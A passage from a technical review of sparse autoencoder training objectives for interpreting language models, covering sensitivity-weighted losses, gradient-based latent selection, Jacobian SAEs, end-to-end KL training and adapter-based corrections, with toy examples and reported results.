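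These directions form the null space of M, and a loss that consists only of e'Me does not constrain errors along them. In the two-feature example, let M = ww' with w = (0.01, 2). An error of 200 along A and −1 along B adds nothing to the loss, because the resulting logit shifts of 2 and −2 cancel. That error along A is twenty times A's usual size. The SAE could also merge the two features into one latent that records only their combined effect on the logit, which would defeat the purpose of separating them.

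Some researchers regard the zero weights as correct. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues that two activations with the same output are equivalent for steering, so the distance between them should be zero. It criticises ordinary distance for counting thousands of directions that have no effect on behaviour. Zero weights are harder to accept for an SAE, because its users want to know what the network represents, and a direction that has no effect on one output may affect another.

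This happened in the neutrino model. Standard SAEs found a "bright-clean" latent, which is active on events with a lot of light and few of the less reliable detector signals. Removing it changed the direction head's error by only about 0.03 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained four dictionaries to preserve the predicted direction, two of them also with an MSE term. The best candidate for a bright-clean latent in the two without MSE had an AUROC of about 0.53, while the two with MSE had latents that scored 0.87–0.88. AUROC is the probability that a latent is more active on a random bright-clean event than on a random other event, so 0.5 is chance.

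The feature was useful after all. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the bright-clean latent from a standard SAE's reconstruction, the second head's estimate of the error rose by roughly a third. They used only four dictionaries, and their loss measured the angle between predictions directly instead of using M. But it has the same weakness as a loss that uses M, since neither penalises errors that leave the chosen output unchanged.

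The simplest remedy is to keep plain MSE in the loss as an anchor:

‖e‖² + b e'Me = e'(I + bM)e

Every direction now has a weight of at least 1, and b sets how much extra weight the sensitive ones get. Wang and colleagues also add a multiple of the identity matrix to M, but they do so because their method has to invert M, which is impossible when some of its weights are zero.

### How large the extra weight must be

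With the anchor in place, a small b may not change which feature the SAE keeps. Take the loss ‖e‖² + b(e·w)² with w = (0.01, 2) again. Dropping A costs 100 + 0.01b, and dropping B costs 1 + 4b. If the SAE has room for only one of them and they are active equally often, it keeps A until the two costs are equal, at

b = 99/3.99 ≈ 24.8

and keeps B when b is larger. At b = 10, dropping B costs 41, a large increase from 1, yet the SAE still chooses A. So a researcher who tries only small values of b could conclude that sensitivity makes no difference to the features.

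The crossover depends on how often the features are active. If B were active a tenth as often as A, b would have to exceed about 256. It also depends on the accuracy of the approximation. For KL divergence at p = 0.5, the crossover comes when the approximate KL has a weight of about 198 relative to MSE. The exact KL divergence is lower for B, so its weight would have to be about 229.

A deeper difficulty is that the value of b depends on the coordinates of the activation space. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that a model's predictions do not determine a unique coordinate system for its activations. Any invertible linear change of coordinates can leave the predictions unchanged if the rest of the network compensates for it. For instance, the network could represent A at a hundredth of its size and multiply it by 100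 in the next layer. A would then have size 0.1 and an effect of 1 per unit, and the output would be the same. But minimizing plain MSE would now favor keeping B, since dropping A would add only 0.01 to the error, while dropping B would still add 1.

The cost e'Me with the Fisher matrix does not depend on the scale at which the network stores each feature, because J changes in the opposite way to the error and the two changes cancel. The anchor brings back some of this dependence, but without it the loss ignores everything except the effect on the model's output. A value of b that works well at one layer may not suit another.

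### Weights based on other criteria

M can also be chosen without using the model's output. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a "reweighted remedy" to help the SAE recover features that superposition has mixed together. It multiplies each coordinate of the error by its own constant before squaring, so M is diagonal. In their theory, interference between overlapping features causes part of the gap between reconstructing activations and recovering the underlying features, so they give less weight to coordinates that mix many features. Nobody can observe this mixing in a real model, so they use variance as a proxy and assume that higher variance means less mixing.

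The method was tested with TopK SAEs on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Weights proportional to variance raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. Weights proportional to the square root of variance raised scores by about 1.4 points on average, but two layers got slightly worse.

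In the two-feature example, this remedy would do the opposite of a sensitivity weight. If A and B each had their own coordinate, A's variance would be 100 times B's, so the weighted loss would favour A even more than MSE does. A method that doesn't use the output can therefore raise interpretability scores. If a sensitivity-weighted SAE scored higher than a standard one, the gain might come from reweighting the error in itself rather than from using sensitivity to do it. A fair test would include a third SAE, weighted by something other than sensitivity.

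### The missing experiment

No published SAE appears to use the full Fisher matrix M, or the Jacobian of a model's later layers, as a fixed weight on its reconstruction error. Zaher and colleagues define the matrix for SAE activations and describe a mismatch between it and the standard loss, but they do not compute it, and they leave a training objective based on the model's output distribution to future work. The closest exceptions are SAEs trained on the logits, such as those of Xiao and Wilson, which minimise a squared logit error. At the output layer, the map from activations to logits is linear, so J is a constant matrix.

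Two other methods have similar names but different purposes. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a Jacobian term to the loss to make the computation between two sets of latents sparse, rather than to weight reconstruction errors. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) adjusts the SAE's updates using the Fisher information of the SAE's distribution, not the language model's.

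The obstacle may be mostly practical. A separate matrix for every token takes too many computing resources, an average can misrepresent most tokens, and a sampled gradient requires a backward pass through the model. Researchers who run that backward pass can instead use the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss, which requires no sampling.

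## Can gradients guide which features are learned?

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed adding the gradient of the next-token loss to the SAE's loss, and Olmo and colleagues used the same gradient to decide which latents are active. Jacobian SAEs, introduced in 2025, penalise the slopes between the latents of two SAEs.

### Attribution dictionary learning

In April 2024, Chris Olah and three colleagues at Anthropic described attribution dictionary learning as an open problem. They saw a feature as both a representation of the input and an action that affects the model's output. Standard SAE training makes representations sparse by limiting how many latents are active. Olah and colleagues wanted actions to be sparse too, so that only a few latents would have much effect on the loss for any one token.

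They estimate that effect with attribution, which is activation times gradient. Let g be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation x, and let dᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i. Raising zᵢ by one unit moves the reconstruction by dᵢ, which changes the loss by about dᵢ·g. The latent's total contribution is therefore about

aᵢ = zᵢ(dᵢ·g)

and the proposed SAE loss is

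‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ + α Σ |aᵢ| + β |(x − x̂)·g|

The first two terms are the usual squared error and L1 penalty. The α term penalises the size of each latent's attribution. The β term penalises unexplained attribution, which is the estimated effect of the reconstruction error on the loss.

Both new terms use the same gradient, g. Multiplying g by the transposed decoder matrix gives dᵢ·g for every latent at once, and the unexplained attribution takes one more dot product. Since g depends on the language model and the text but not on the SAE, researchers can compute it when they collect the activations and store it with them. This doubles the storage, but SAE training doesn't have to run the language model again.

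Removing a latent is often a large change, so the gradient could mispredict its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient estimates on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among the latents whose removal had any effect on the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. The loss above uses only the size of each attribution, not its sign, so another of their results is more relevant. Groups of latents chosen by attribution had larger average effects when removed on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation or by the coefficients of a linear probe.

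### How the two terms interact

The unexplained-attribution term sums the effects of everything missing from the reconstruction before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is", and the next word is "Canberra". One feature makes "Canberra" more likely, and another makes "Sydney" more likely. If leaving out the first would raise the loss by 1 and leaving out the second would lower it by 1, the term does not penalize an SAE for omitting both, even though both features are influential.

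The two features will usually have unequal effects on other texts, so the penalty still discourages the omission on average. Only features with opposite effects in every context would go completely unpenalized. Taking the absolute value also penalizes an error that improves the prediction as much as one that harms it. This is appropriate because an SAE should describe the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

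The α term takes the absolute value of each latent's attribution, so positive and negative attributions can't cancel. For example, an activation might consist of one unit of a direction that affects the loss and three units of a perpendicular direction that doesn't. If the slope of the loss along the first direction is 1, two latents aligned with these directions have attributions of 1 and 0. Two latents at 45 degrees to them could also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but their attributions would be 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, but the penalty is 1 for the aligned latents and 3 for the rotated ones. The α term therefore favours dictionaries that separate directions that affect the loss from directions that don't.

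However, it also makes influential latents more expensive to use. The two sparsity penalties add up to Σ zᵢ(λ + α|dᵢ·g|), so a latent costs more when it points along the gradient. This matters when an SAE has to choose between features. In the earlier two-feature example, with two equally likely next tokens, the attribution is 0.05 for the large feature A and 1 for the small feature B, ignoring signs. With λ set to zero for simplicity, the costs of keeping only one of them are:

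keep A: 1 + 0.05α + β

keep B: 100 + α + 0.05β

The SAE keeps B only if β exceeds α by more than about 104. If α and β are equal, the two new terms cancel and the SAE keeps A, as it would under plain MSE. Adding gradients to the loss in this form protects influential features only if the penalty for missing their effects outweighs the penalty for using them.

Olah and colleagues tried the loss briefly on a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the features seemed about as good as their usual ones. They published no measurements and did not consider the test conclusive. A one-layer model is also unlikely to show a difference, because it has little computation downstream of the SAE.

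No later publication appears to test the full loss. Olmo and colleagues report that training with gradients in the loss tended to be unstable and computationally demanding, but they don't say which losses they tried. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related objective by Menon and colleagues, who worked with models of formal languages. They added a causal term to the loss so that changing a latent would have a predictable effect on the model's output.

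### Choosing latents by gradient

The gradient SAE, or g-SAE, of Olmo and colleagues keeps MSE as its loss. It is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing the k active latents. The rule gives each latent the score

zᵢ + βzᵢ|dᵢ·g| = zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

and keeps the k latents with the highest scores. The chosen latents then enter the reconstruction with their ordinary values zᵢ, so the gradient affects which latents are active but not how strongly. The constant β plays a different role here from the one in Anthropic's loss. Olmo and colleagues set it to 100,000, which is less extreme than it sounds: the average slopes they measured along g-SAE latents were between 2 and 3 hundred-thousandths, so the gradient multiplied a typical score by three or four.

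The expression in brackets closely resembles Anthropic's combined sparsity penalty, but a large slope has the opposite effect. It increases the penalty on a latent under Anthropic's α term, whereas in a g-SAE it makes the latent more likely to be active.

Suppose k = 1 and the two features above are active on the same token. A's score is 10(1 + 0.005β) and B's is 1 + β, so the g-SAE selects B once β is above about 9.5. The squared error on that token is then 100, whereas selecting A would give 1. The selection rule can therefore select a feature even when another would give a lower loss.

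Selection also affects what the SAE learns. When the rule sets a latent to zero on a token, the latent has no influence on the reconstruction, so the token doesn't update the latent's encoder row or decoder column. If two latents have similar values and one points in a more influential direction, the rule will select that one more often, so it will be updated more often. Olmo and colleagues argue that with a large β, the decoder has to reconstruct activations from influential directions, and the encoder has to learn to break activations down into them.

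This pressure is indirect, though. The rule either selects a latent or doesn't, and training doesn't adjust the latents to improve their scores. Once a latent is selected, training changes its weights to reduce the squared error, even if that means representing a large component with no effect on the output. Selection still influences which latents are trained on each token, but it isn't obvious in advance whether this or the squared error will have more influence on the features learned.

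The gradient can also miss important latents on an activation plateau. Olmo and colleagues suggest adding higher-order derivatives to the score, but they don't know how to do this efficiently.

### Fidelity on GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues compared g-SAEs with standard TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They measured the loss increase as a fraction of the model's original loss. With 15,360 latents, both types had similar NMSE at the same L0, but g-SAEs had a slightly lower loss increase, mainly at higher L0. One would expect this result if the selection rule moved errors into directions that matter less.

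They also varied the dictionary size while keeping 32 latents active per token. As the dictionary grew, the loss increase fell faster for g-SAEs than for TopK SAEs. They then trained both types on GPT-2 models of different sizes, using a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. The g-SAEs had a lower average loss increase at every model size.

These results are consistent, but the advantage in the main comparison is small and all the models belong to one family. The SAEs in that comparison were trained on only about 14 million tokens, a small fraction of Anthropic's default, and differences between methods this early in training may not persist.

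The g-SAEs also had fewer dead latents. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of their latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK, so a g-SAE had about 16% more working latents than a TopK SAE of the same width. This may be because gradients change from token to token, which lets some latents become active even though their values alone would never rank high enough. Random noise in the ranking might have a similar effect. But a larger working dictionary should normally improve NMSE as well, and NMSE barely changed, so the extra working latents probably don't fully explain the lower loss increase.

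It is harder to tell whether the dictionary improved or only the choice of latents did. Olmo and colleagues do not report applying the gradient rule to a finished TopK dictionary or the ordinary rule to a finished g-SAE dictionary, either of which would help separate the two explanations. Gradients can be useful after training, as in the GradSAE method from *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), which uses output gradients to find the most influential latents in an SAE. If a TopK dictionary with the gradient rule matched a g-SAE's fidelity, the gain would not be evidence of better features. The steering tests by Olmo and colleagues are more direct evidence about the dictionary, because they use decoder directions without the selection rule.

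### Dependence on the next token

The gradient g comes from the loss on the actual next token, so the active latents of a g-SAE depend on text the model hasn't yet processed.

Suppose the model gives one of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.9, and both A and B affect that token's logit. With k = 1 and β = 20, the same activation gives these scores:

| Actual next token | Score of A | Score of B | Active latent |
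|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one | 10.2 | 5 | A |
| The unlikely one | 11.8 | 37 | B |

The model's internal state is the same in both rows when it makes the prediction. The loss is nine times as steep when the unlikely token comes next, which is enough to change which latent is active. Researchers usually interpret an active latent as a sign of what the model represents at that point in the text, but a g-SAE latent can be active partly because of how the text continues.

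This also complicates the fidelity results. The loss increase measures how much worse the model predicts the actual next token after the replacement, and the g-SAE, unlike a TopK SAE, has already used that token to decide which latents to keep. Some of the g-SAE's advantage may therefore come from this extra information. KL divergence would be a fairer measure because it covers the whole vocabulary, and the comparison would be fairer still if the gradient came from a token sampled from the model's predictions.

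The rule also has practical limits. The end of a prompt has no next token, and so no loss from which to compute g. At earlier positions, using the SAE requires running the rest of the model forwards and then backwards. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, although in practice training on GPT-2 models did not take significantly more compute than training TopK SAEs.

Setting β to zero after training would remove the gradient, but the SAE would then select latents by a rule it hadn't trained with. Averaging g over the model's predicted tokens wouldn't work either, because that average is always zero. A better replacement for |dᵢ·g| would be √(dᵢ'Mdᵢ), where M is the Fisher matrix. This is the typical size of the slope along dᵢ over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. It doesn't depend on the actual next token, but it takes more computation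 than a single gradient.

Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem after training. It uses the gradient only in the loss, so the trained encoder needs only the activation as input.

### Jacobian SAEs

Each layer of a transformer usually contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Lucy Farnik and colleagues train two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. They want each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, so that people can follow how the MLP computes it. They compare this to reading a Python function, which is much easier with five arguments than with 32,000.

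To measure the dependence, they decode the input latents, run the MLP on the result, and encode the MLP's output into output latents. The Jacobian J contains the slopes of this whole calculation: Jᵢⱼ is the change in output latent i per unit change in input latent j. The loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where λ now sets the weight of the Jacobian penalty. With λ = 0, this is the same as training two separate TopK SAEs. The loss has no term for the language model's predictions, and the slopes cover only one MLP.

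Computing J in full would be impractical. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k latents are active on each side, and the TopK step makes the slopes between all other pairs zero. That leaves k² entries to compute per token, or 1,024 for k = 32.

These entries would still take k backward passes with standard software, so Farnik and colleagues derived them by hand for the type of MLP used in GPT-2:

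J = E W₂ diag(φ′(h)) W₁ D

From right to left, D contains the decoder directions of the k active input latents, and W₁ maps them to the MLP's neurons. The term φ′(h) then scales each neuron's value by the slope of its activation function at its current input h. W₂ maps the result to the MLP's output, and E contains the encoder rows of the k active output latents. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE, so the penalty added less than 10% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

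Farnik and colleagues first trained the second SAE on the MLP's outputs from the first SAE's reconstructions. This made training unstable, because every change to the first SAE also changed the second's training data. They then switched to the MLP's real outputs, which solved the problem and kept both SAEs closer to the original model.

### Sparser connections and their cost

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. An L1 penalty could do this by shrinking all the slopes, so Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian. The norms that reflect all the entries fell, while those that depend mainly on the few largest entries stayed about the same. The slopes got slightly smaller overall, but most of the change came from the weaker connections.

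A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, but this matters less across a single MLP than across the rest of a language model. In Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from individual input latents, whose median value was 2.5, and measured the effect on the output latents. The gradient predicted the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of input-output pairs. In most of the other pairs, the subtraction switched the output latent off.

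With λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M, the Jacobian was much sparser than with standard SAEs, the model's loss was only slightly higher, and automated interpretability scores were similar. In smaller models, reconstruction and fidelity deteriorated when λ rose above 1, almost entirely because of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not identify the reason. One possible reason is that their training fixes the length of decoder directions but not of encoder rows, so shrinking the output encoder would be an easy way to reduce the slopes, but it would also make ŷ too small.

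One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M links two latents that are both active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". This pair is easy to describe, but the MLP seems to be passing on information more than computing something new. Farnik and colleagues call interpreting pairs a subtle problem and leave most of it to future work.

They also trained both types of SAE on models with random weights. Unlike the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested, Jacobian sparsity distinguished trained models from random ones. The Jacobians were sparser for trained models even with standard SAEs, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in trained models than in random ones. However, the comparison counts slopes above fixed thresholds, so a difference in overall scale between trained and random weights could explain some of the gap.

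An independent test produced weaker results. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) trained Jacobian SAEs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between input and output latents by importance, removed more and more of the less important ones, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's output. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means a few connections are enough to preserve the output.

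They tuned the penalty separately for each layer. Compared with TopK SAEs, Jacobian SAEs scored 25% lower in the second layer and 10% lower in the third, but 14% higher in the fourth. In the first layer, their score was about seven times as high, although both scores were very small. The improvement over all four layers was 8.5%.

Fillingham and colleagues could not extend the method from the MLP to a whole transformer layer because attention, which moves information between tokens, makes each output depend on many positions in the text. They estimate that in GPT-2 small, a full Jacobian across attention for one text of maximum length would take 2.25 terabytes of memory.

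### Sparse computation and output fidelity

A pair of SAEs can have very sparse connections and still describe the model badly. In the extreme case, the output SAE's latents never change, so the Jacobian is all zeros and people learn nothing about the MLP. Two SAEs can also reconstruct their activations perfectly while every output latent depends on every active input latent.

Fillingham and colleagues separated the two properties by calculating their score in a second way. Instead of the original model, they used the model with both SAE reconstructions in place and no connections cut as the reference. This version measures the effect of cutting connections and largely ignores the damage that the SAEs have already done. In the third layer, the two versions gave these scores, in units of 100,000:

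| Jacobian penalty | Reference: original model | Reference: model with both SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 0.0033 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.10 |

A moderate penalty improved both scores. The largest penalty reduced the second score by about 90% but raised the first to more than two and a half times its starting value. The resulting SAEs were easy to describe with a few connections but matched the original model much less closely.

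Preserving a layer's output doesn't guarantee a correct account of its computation either. Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse latents. The layer in his example computes the absolute value of each number in its input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a dedicated latent for it. This latent helped the transcoder handle the repeated input with fewer active latents, but it corresponded to nothing in the layer, which treats that input like any other.

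Olah removed the special latent by penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, so he multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In Jacobian SAEs, the penalty is instead used to make the connections sparse, because the slopes already pass through the real MLP. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its slopes may be wrong and need to be matched to the real ones.

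Even then, a transcoder could largely avoid the L1 penalty by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases. The large weights give these latents steep slopes, while the biases keep their activations small. Olah also doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds many small slopes that don't belong to any feature.

A replacement may be more likely to learn a wrong mechanism when it covers several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose latents can contribute directly to the outputs of many later layers. In a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, these transcoders could replace the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. They still matched the toy model's behaviour, but the resulting explanation omitted the intermediate steps.

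## What happens when the dictionary is trained through the rest of the model?

The most direct way to train an SAE on its downstream effects is to put its reconstruction into the language model during training and penalise the change in the output. Braun and colleagues introduced this approach, called end-to-end training, in 2024. It needs neither a sensitivity matrix nor the gradient of the next-token loss, because running the later layers measures the effect of the errors directly.

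### Two end-to-end losses

Every training step runs the language model on the same text twice. The first run is an ordinary one and gives the output distribution p at each position. In the second run, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer for every token, and the later layers turn the reconstructions into a new distribution q. The simpler of the two losses that Braun and colleagues tested is

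KL(p, q) + λ‖z‖₁

The gradient of this loss flows back through the later layers to the SAE. The language model's weights stay frozen, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the SAE.

Each end-to-end update moves the reconstruction x̂ in whatever direction brings q closer to p, whereas an MSE update moves it towards the activation x. The end-to-end loss doesn't compare x̂ with x at all. The gradient of the KL divergence from p to q with respect to the logits is q − p, and the backward pass multiplies this by J' to give J'(q − p). When the error e is small, this is approximately −Me, the gradient of ½e'Me with the Fisher matrix M described earlier. End-to-end training therefore in effect uses a separate M for each token without computing any of them.

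Training through the rest of the model also captures two effects that M leaves out. The later layers process the actual reconstruction, so the loss reflects the actual effect of a large error rather than an estimate from a slope. And because the SAE replaces the activation at every position, the loss includes how errors at different positions reinforce or cancel each other when a later token depends on both. But this loss shares one weakness with M, which is that it doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged.

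Braun and colleagues worried about what an SAE might do with this freedom. It could learn a direction that triggers some later computation the model normally uses for another purpose, or doesn't use at all, and still produce the right output. Their second loss therefore adds the squared error at later layers:

KL(p, q) + λ‖z‖₁ + β · avgₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

Here aₖ is the original activation at a later layer k, âₖ is the activation there when the reconstruction is in place, and avgₖ averages over the later layers. The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE can drop parts of the activation that nothing downstream uses.

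They trained SAEs with both losses, and with ordinary MSE, on GPT-2 small. For a detailed comparison they picked three SAEs from just before layer 6 with similar loss increases:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later-layer MSE | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same fidelity, the KL-only SAE needed 40% as many active latents per token as the MSE-trained one. At layers 2 and 10, KL-only SAEs needed 33 and 62 active latents, compared with 74 and 163 for MSE-trained SAEs with roughly similar loss increases. At layer 6, with L0 fixed at any value between 50 and 300, SAEs trained with either end-to-end loss increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as MSE-trained SAEs did. The improvement also appeared on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple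 children's stories.

The later-layer term usually reduces sparsity somewhat at a given loss increase, but not always. At layer 2, with about 18 active latents, the SAE trained with this term had a loss increase of 0.039, slightly below the KL-only SAE's 0.043. An extra term can't lower the best achievable KL divergence, so it may have made training easier at that layer.

### The same output by a different route

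Braun and colleagues then compared activations at each later layer with and without the SAE. The three SAEs in the table preserved the model's output about equally well, but the KL-only SAE had a much larger squared error at every later layer. With that SAE, the later layers reached nearly the same predictions from quite different activations.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the reconstructions. At layer 6, KL-only reconstructions had on average 31% of the length of the original activation (excluding the first token, which is an outlier), compared with 92% for the MSE-trained SAE. At 31% of the length, even a reconstruction pointing in exactly the right direction would have a squared error of 0.69², or 48% of the activation's squared length. Transformers normalise an activation before using it, so later layers can largely undo the shrinkage. Without an MSE term, little in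 the training loss counteracts the L1 penalty, which favours small latents.

Length is only part of the explanation. The reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions than those of the MSE-trained SAE, which had the advantage of many more active latents. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the KL-only SAE looked much better but remained the worst of the three. Shrinkage also does some harm, because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and a shrunken activation has too little weight relative to what later layers add.

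In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the model might represent at layer 6 only that the text is about Australia and that a capital should come next, then combine these facts in later layers to predict "Canberra". A KL-trained latent could instead write a direction at layer 6 that directly raises the logit of "Canberra". The output would still be right, but a researcher reading the latents would wrongly conclude that the model had already found the answer by that layer.

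The second loss discourages such shortcuts because they would make "Canberra" appear too early, in the activations at layers 7 and 8. In the experiments, it reduced the errors at later layers to almost those of the MSE-trained SAE, with about half as many active latents. The error at layer 6 stayed higher, as expected, since the loss has no term for that layer.

The later-layer term brings back some of the original problem with MSE. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so an error at layer 6 is still present at layer 7 unless something cancels it, and the term penalises the error whether or not any layer uses its direction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage features that are less functionally important. Their clearest example of an SAE ignoring a useless direction is the high-variance direction before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where they had set β fifty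 times lower than at layer 6.

### Goodhart's law

Braun and colleagues raise an objection to their own method based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They reply that explaining more of the network's performance is itself part of the goal.

The reply works if the goal is a compact set of latents that preserves the model's behaviour. If the goal is to learn how the model arrives at that behaviour, their own results support the objection. The KL-only and MSE-trained SAEs in the table have almost identical loss increases but very different effects on the later layers, so the loss increase can't show which SAE follows the model's computation. KL-only SAEs also learn quite different latents when the random seed changes, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. The later-layer term partly answers the objection,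 but it also makes the error at later layers a training target, so that error is no longer an independent check either.

### Fine-tuning at the end of training

End-to-end training runs the whole language model forwards and backwards at every step, which takes a lot of compute for large models. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on MSE as usual and switched to a combination of KL divergence and MSE for only the last 25 million tokens. That is 0.5–10% of a typical SAE training run, which uses between 250 million and 5 billion tokens. This short fine-tune cut the loss increase by 20–50%.

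He compared this with using the combined loss from the start. Both versions saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active latents, the fine-tuned SAE did slightly better than the one trained end to end. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, he trained SAEs with 65,000 latents at four levels of sparsity:

| Active latents (k) | Fine-tuning compared with end-to-end training |
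|---|---|
| 20 | Worse, and still improving when training stopped |
| 40 | As good or better |
| 80 | As good or better |
| 160 | As good or better; MSE alone also matched end-to-end training |

Karvonen describes his end-to-end baseline as the method of Braun and colleagues, but it matches neither of their losses. It combines KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer, whereas their second loss combines KL divergence with squared error at later layers. They had mentioned his combination as a variant to try. An SAE that must reconstruct its own layer has much less freedom to drop directions that the model doesn't use. The experiment therefore shows that a short fine-tune can replace full training on the combined loss, but not that it matches KL-only training or training with later-layer terms.

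The result at k = 20 may be the most informative about the choice of features, because the objective matters most when capacity is limited. At k = 160 the SAE can describe most of the activation, and MSE alone was enough. A dictionary trained on MSE for 475 million tokens might need more than 25 million tokens of fine-tuning to learn different features. But Karvonen suggests a simpler explanation for k = 20, that the fine-tune needed more data or a different learning rate.

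He also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The model's loss with the SAE in place was almost the same as after fine-tuning on the combined loss, but the squared error was much worse. So keeping the MSE term during fine-tuning barely reduces output fidelity, and it keeps the reconstructions closer to the original activations. The combined loss has no term for later layers, but closer reconstructions leave less room for those layers to reach a similar output through different computations.

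Better fidelity did not reliably improve other results. On several SAEBench tests, the SAEs trained end to end scored lower than the others despite similar cross-entropy.

### Changing the model instead of the SAE

The damage done by a reconstruction depends on the SAE and on the layers that receive its output, so one can also reduce it by changing those layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze a finished SAE and adjusted the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

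Wx + ABx

A has r columns and B has r rows, where the rank r is much smaller than the dimensions of W. The training loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output and that of the adapted model with the SAE in place.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers would have changed the SAE's inputs and possibly its sparsity. With 15 million tokens of training, the adapters removed 30–55% of the loss increase. The improvement was larger for sparser SAEs and for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

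They also trained their own TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, using either MSE or KL divergence alone, and adapted a model around the MSE-trained ones. The KL-only SAEs here use the simpler end-to-end loss of Braun and colleagues, except that TopK takes the place of the L1 penalty. These are the approximate loss increases that each method reached:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
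| SAE trained on MSE | 0.12 | over 0.18 |
| SAE trained on KL only | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| SAE trained on MSE, with an adapted model | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Adapting the model was much faster than end-to-end training, but on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE, trained only on KL divergence, reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues stopped training it after more than a week, possibly before it had finished, so its loss might have fallen further. This result is a reason not to read Karvonen's comparison as proof that low-compute corrections always match full end-to-end training.

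On Gemma-2-2B, the KL-only SAE increased the loss by only about a quarter less than the MSE-trained SAE did, whereas Braun and colleagues had found reductions of more than half on GPT-2 small. The experiments differ in several ways. The Gemma SAEs used TopK, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, so the MSE baseline was probably stronger. They also trained on 2 billion tokens, about five times as many as the GPT-2 SAEs.

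Adapters help more when several SAEs are used at once, because later SAEs receive activations that earlier ones have distorted. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, 15 million tokens of adaptation reduced the model's cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78. With three SAEs, it fell from 3.55 to 2.45, below the 2.60 of the unadapted model with a single SAE.

Chen and colleagues found that activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original ones with adapters than without. By this measure, which had raised concern about KL-only SAEs, the adapted model did not reach its output through different computations. The improvement was an average, though. The effects varied widely, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

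Adapters placed only after the SAE remove up to 55% of the loss increase, even though every latent keeps its direction and is active on exactly the same tokens. A reduction of this size in another experiment is therefore not enough on its own to show that an SAE has found better features. Unlike fine-tuning the SAE, adaptation also has the drawback that the researcher ends up studying a modified model.

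### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen found that combining these methods works hardly better than using one alone. He placed a small linear map after a frozen SAE, which changed a reconstruction x̂ to x̂ + UVx̂, where U and V are thin matrices as in LoRA. This gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, and a small neural network in the same place did about as well. But when he added either one to an already fine-tuned SAE, the loss barely improved. He concluded that MSE training leaves a common, easily correctable error, and that the methods mostly correct this same error.

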